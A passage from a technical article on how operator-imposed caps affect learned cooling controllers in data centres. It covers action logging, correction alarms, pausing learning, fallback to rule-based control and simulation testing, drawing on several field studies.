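None of these plant studies isolates the effect of a bound that an operator adds without giving the controller any information about it. The software in Luo and colleagues' buildings could change an action after the planner had chosen it, but they don't report energy results separately for the hours when it did so. They also didn't compare variants of their controller in the live trials, because each variant would have needed a long run in varied weather. It is therefore unclear from the total saving of 9 per cent whether such corrections had no effect or reduced the saving by several percentage points.

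A direct test could extend the alternating-days method. The operator would put a mild cap on one valve on randomly chosen days, to keep the risk low, and the software would give the planner the cap's value on half of those days. Comparing capped and uncapped days would measure the cap's total effect. Comparing the capped days with and without this information would measure how much performance suffers when the planner doesn't have it.

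### Logging proposed and executed actions

Engineers need a record of each stage between the policy and the equipment, because the same executed action can have different causes. Suppose the hall is too warm and the policy proposes opening the first valve to 0.8.

| Command sent to the valve | Measured opening | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | A software limit, such as an operator's cap |
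| 0.8 | 0.4 | A jammed valve or a limit inside its own controller |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | A problem elsewhere, such as a fouled coil |

The record should also include the limit in force, the version of the software that converts commands, and the units, since some of Luo and colleagues' sensors used different units from the constraints.

None of the plant studies measures the benefit of logging both actions, but Luo and colleagues found a related practice useful in the field. They regularly compared their learned controller's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, they found that the rule-based controller had taken an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. They then worked with Trane to relax those limits.

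### Alarms on corrections

A brief correction may cause only a short delay, but a lasting one can take the plant into unfamiliar states, so an alarm should respond to both size and duration. It could, for example, sound when the average gap between the proposed and executed openings over the past hour reaches 0.2. With five-minute steps, a single correction of 0.4 raises that average by only about 0.03. If the correction continues at that size, the alarm sounds after half an hour.

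This measure is based on reasoning alone. The automatic monitoring in the field trials responded to violated constraints, not to the size of corrections, and the threshold of 0.2 is only an illustration. A useful threshold would depend on how quickly the plant drifts. The alarm also can't detect that a limit is too tight if the planner already knows the limit, because the planner's proposals respect it and there is no correction to measure. Comparing the planner's decisions with those of the rule-based controller can reveal that problem.

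### Stopping learning while a bound is active

If a learner records a command of 0.8 when the valve opened only to 0.4, it may learn that the valve has little effect. Suspending updates prevents this, and a short suspension loses little data.

The case for suspension also rests on reasoning alone, since none of these plant studies compared learning with and without it. A hidden cap could have had a particularly large effect in Lazic and colleagues' system. To avoid filling the model with steady-state data, their software updated it only when a prediction was wrong by more than two standard deviations. If the software recorded commands instead of measured openings, the prediction errors caused by a cap would have led it to select those data for learning.

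Suspending learning is a poor response to a cap that lasts all summer, because the controller would never learn to use the second valve. An engineer could instead record the executed opening and the cap, and resume learning with the cap as an input. Logging should continue even during a short suspension, so that engineers can later decide which records to use.

### Handing control to a conventional controller

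A rule-based controller can take over when the learned one finds no allowed action or behaves unexpectedly, which returns the plant to a familiar way of operating. This fallback has the most support from practice, because Luo et al. and Gamble and Gao both used it in working plants. Neither group reports how often it was needed or compares it with leaving the learned controller running, so the evidence shows that it is practical but not how much harm it prevents.

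The bound still applies after fallback to the conventional controller. If the first valve can't open past 0.4, that controller can't open it further either, and it must account for the cap to avoid windup. Its standby state should follow the executed openings so that it doesn't start from an old command. Google's gradual transfer addresses the risk of a sudden change, and Trane's manual switch prevents rapid alternation between the two controllers.

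Periods when the fallback rules are in control may also produce poor training data. Luo and colleagues had about ten times as much data from the rules as from their learned controller, but they eventually trained only on data from the learned controller. The rules had varied some commands too little for the model to learn their effects.

### Testing a bound in simulation first

Simulating a cap before applying it to real equipment can show whether the other controls compensate for it. Zhang and colleagues warn that projecting a policy's actions can reduce its return, so they recommend evaluating the policy with the projection included.

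The result is only as reliable as the model. In Zhang and colleagues' digital twin, the average errors for six temperatures, loads and power readings were between 0.5 and 2.9 per cent. But they calibrated it on historical data, so it may be less accurate for a cap the plant has never had. In a real data centre, Lazic and colleagues found that three hours of deliberate exploration gave a better model for control than a week of ordinary operation. Control with the model from ordinary operation cost about 7 per cent more under comparable conditions. Before simulating a cap of 0.4, an engineer should therefore check that the data include openings around 0.4 and enough movement of the second valve to show its effect.

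*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, sets out steps for moving from simulation to full operation. Engineers would develop the policy and its safety layer in simulation, then test the policy on a small physical system. Next, the policy would run in *shadow mode* at a real data centre, logging its decisions without executing them. Finally, it would control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

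Shadow mode can show how often a cap would change the policy's proposed actions. But the existing controller still determines which states the plant reaches, so shadow mode can't show whether the capped policy would let the hall drift to 29 °C. Testing that requires the simulation, the small physical system or the supervised trial, with the cap switched on.
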